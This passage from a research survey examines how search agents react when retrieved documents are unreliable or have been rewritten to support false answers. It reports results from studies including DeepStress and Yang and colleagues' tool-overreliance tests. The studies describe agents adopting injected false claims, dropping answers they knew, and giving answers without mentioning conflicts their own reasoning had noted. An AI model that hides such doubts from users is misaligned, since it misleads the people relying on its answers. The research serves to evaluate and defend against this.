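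When the sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT agents and DR-Tulu more often asked for a particular site or a source such as Wikipedia, and used words like "official" slightly more. When the documents were irrelevant, the same agents named sources less often and instead changed the subject matter of the query. These reactions are sensible and suggest that the agents distinguish unreliable pages from off-topic ones.

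Better queries could not help much in DeepStress because the simulator does not use them when it draws the properties of the next document. An agent that searches for the official site is as likely as before to get a junk page. The results are evidence that some agents try to recover from bad documents, but they don't show whether those attempts would succeed with a real search engine.

Bad documents made most agents search more, which raised their resource use. Average resource use per run, counted in tokens with an added amount for each search, was nearly twice as high with the worst documents as with good ones. For GPT-5-nano at medium effort, it was 3.5 times as high.

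### Search results with a false answer inserted

DeepStress used invented documents, but Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered real ones in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models a live search tool and 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions with regularly updated answers. After each search, another language model rewrote the results to support a false answer, leaving unrelated text unchanged.

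The false answers were plausible, unrelated or invented. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", the right answer to a different question. The invented answer was a name such as Teslan Fengrave.

The table shows how often models gave the false answer after it had appeared in their search results. The last column shows how often a model switched to the plausible false answer on questions it had answered correctly from memory in at least two of three attempts.

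| Model | Plausible (%) | Unrelated (%) | Invented (%) | Dropped a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 4.6 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 | 9.0 | 28.7 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 66.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.2 | 14.0 | 38.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.4 | 16.4 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
| Average of 14 models | 68.0 | 12.6 | 36.9 | 56.4 |

Larger models did better but were still misled. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on part of the question set. All four followed the plausible false answer about half the time and abandoned 33.3% to 40.0% of the answers they had known.

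Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because officeholders and records change, and a model that relied on its memory over five fresh search results would often be wrong. Models followed false results more often on fast-changing facts. But even on facts that never change, they dropped more than half of the answers they had gotten right without searching. All 14 models answered correctly without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

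The experiment is also harder than searching the real web, because the researchers removed the true answer from every result. An agent that searched again found the same false claim, so it could resist only by trusting its own memory or reporting the conflict. In DeepStress, where half the documents could be accurate, an agent had a real chance of finding the true answer by searching further.

Agents rarely told the user that anything was wrong. In the tests with web search and similar tests with a faulty code-running tool, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

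### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table shows average accuracy when the search results were correct and the share of plausible false answers that the models followed.

| Instruction | Accuracy with correct results (%) | Followed the false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 90.9 | 67.6 |
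| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2 | 70.0 |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 93.3 | 72.0 |

All three instructions helped a little. Telling models to compare the results with what they knew worked best against false results, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were right. Telling them to check conflicts avoided this loss but had only a small benefit. It might help more on the real web, because further searches in this test could only return more altered results.

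Labels on the search results had a similarly small effect. When the prompt told models to take the labels into account, they followed the false answer 70.3% of the time if the harness marked each result as low reliability and 74.9% of the time if it marked each as high reliability. The name of the source made almost no difference, with rates of 72.4% for Wikipedia and 72.0% for Reddit.

The largest of these effects is about eight points, against a starting rate of 75%. Prompt wording can change a search agent's score by 40 points when it affects how much the agent searches, but a warning had far less effect on how much these models believed what they read. Evaluators can't assume that adding "be careful with unreliable sources" to the prompt solves the problem.

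### Written thoughts and the actions that follow them

A trajectory is good evidence of where a run went wrong. It shows which documents the agent retrieved, when the last useful one arrived, which candidate the agent chose and which clue it misread. In GLM 5.1's run on the Idaho question, for example, a reader can find the turn where the search moved to India. It is harder to establish why the model made that change, because the only account of its reasons is the text it wrote.

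Models often note a conflict in their reasoning and still give the false answer. In Yang and colleagues' search tests, when the thinking version of Qwen3-235B gave the false answer, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of runs and the correct answer in 28.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite noted a conflict in 62.8% of the reasoning summaries available for such runs, but none of its final answers mentioned it.

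Rousseau and colleagues used a language model to check 15,400 reasoning steps, sampled from about 335,000, for doubts about the documents. Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never expressed any. When every document was irrelevant, SpiqaDR noted the problem in nearly 80% of its steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of its steps on HotpotQA. It still gave a wrong answer to 52.2% of the questions, so expressing a doubt did not reliably lead it to act on that doubt.

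OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a summary may leave out a doubt that appeared in the full text. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 14.6% of the runs in which it followed a false result, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gap between it and Qwen comes from the summaries.

One experiment made DR-Tulu act without reasoning first, by closing each block of reasoning as soon as the model began it. With good documents, accuracy fell only from 59.8% to 55.1%. With irrelevant documents, accuracy stayed about the same (11.6% with reasoning and 11.8% without), but the model failed in different ways. Without reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer rose from 33.8% to 73.9%, and the share that ended without a valid answer fell from 36.1% to 3.3%.

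This is evidence that having written thoughts changes how DR-Tulu behaves, but it doesn't show that any particular thought led to the next action, since removing all the reasoning also removes any other benefit of the extra text. Yao and colleagues' 2022 comparison of ReAct with acting alone has the same limit.

To test how a single thought affects a run, a researcher would have to delete or change it, keep everything before it the same, and let the agent continue. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did this on HotpotQA with documents instead of thoughts. A test on thoughts would need several reruns of each version, because two runs from the same starting point can diverge by chance.
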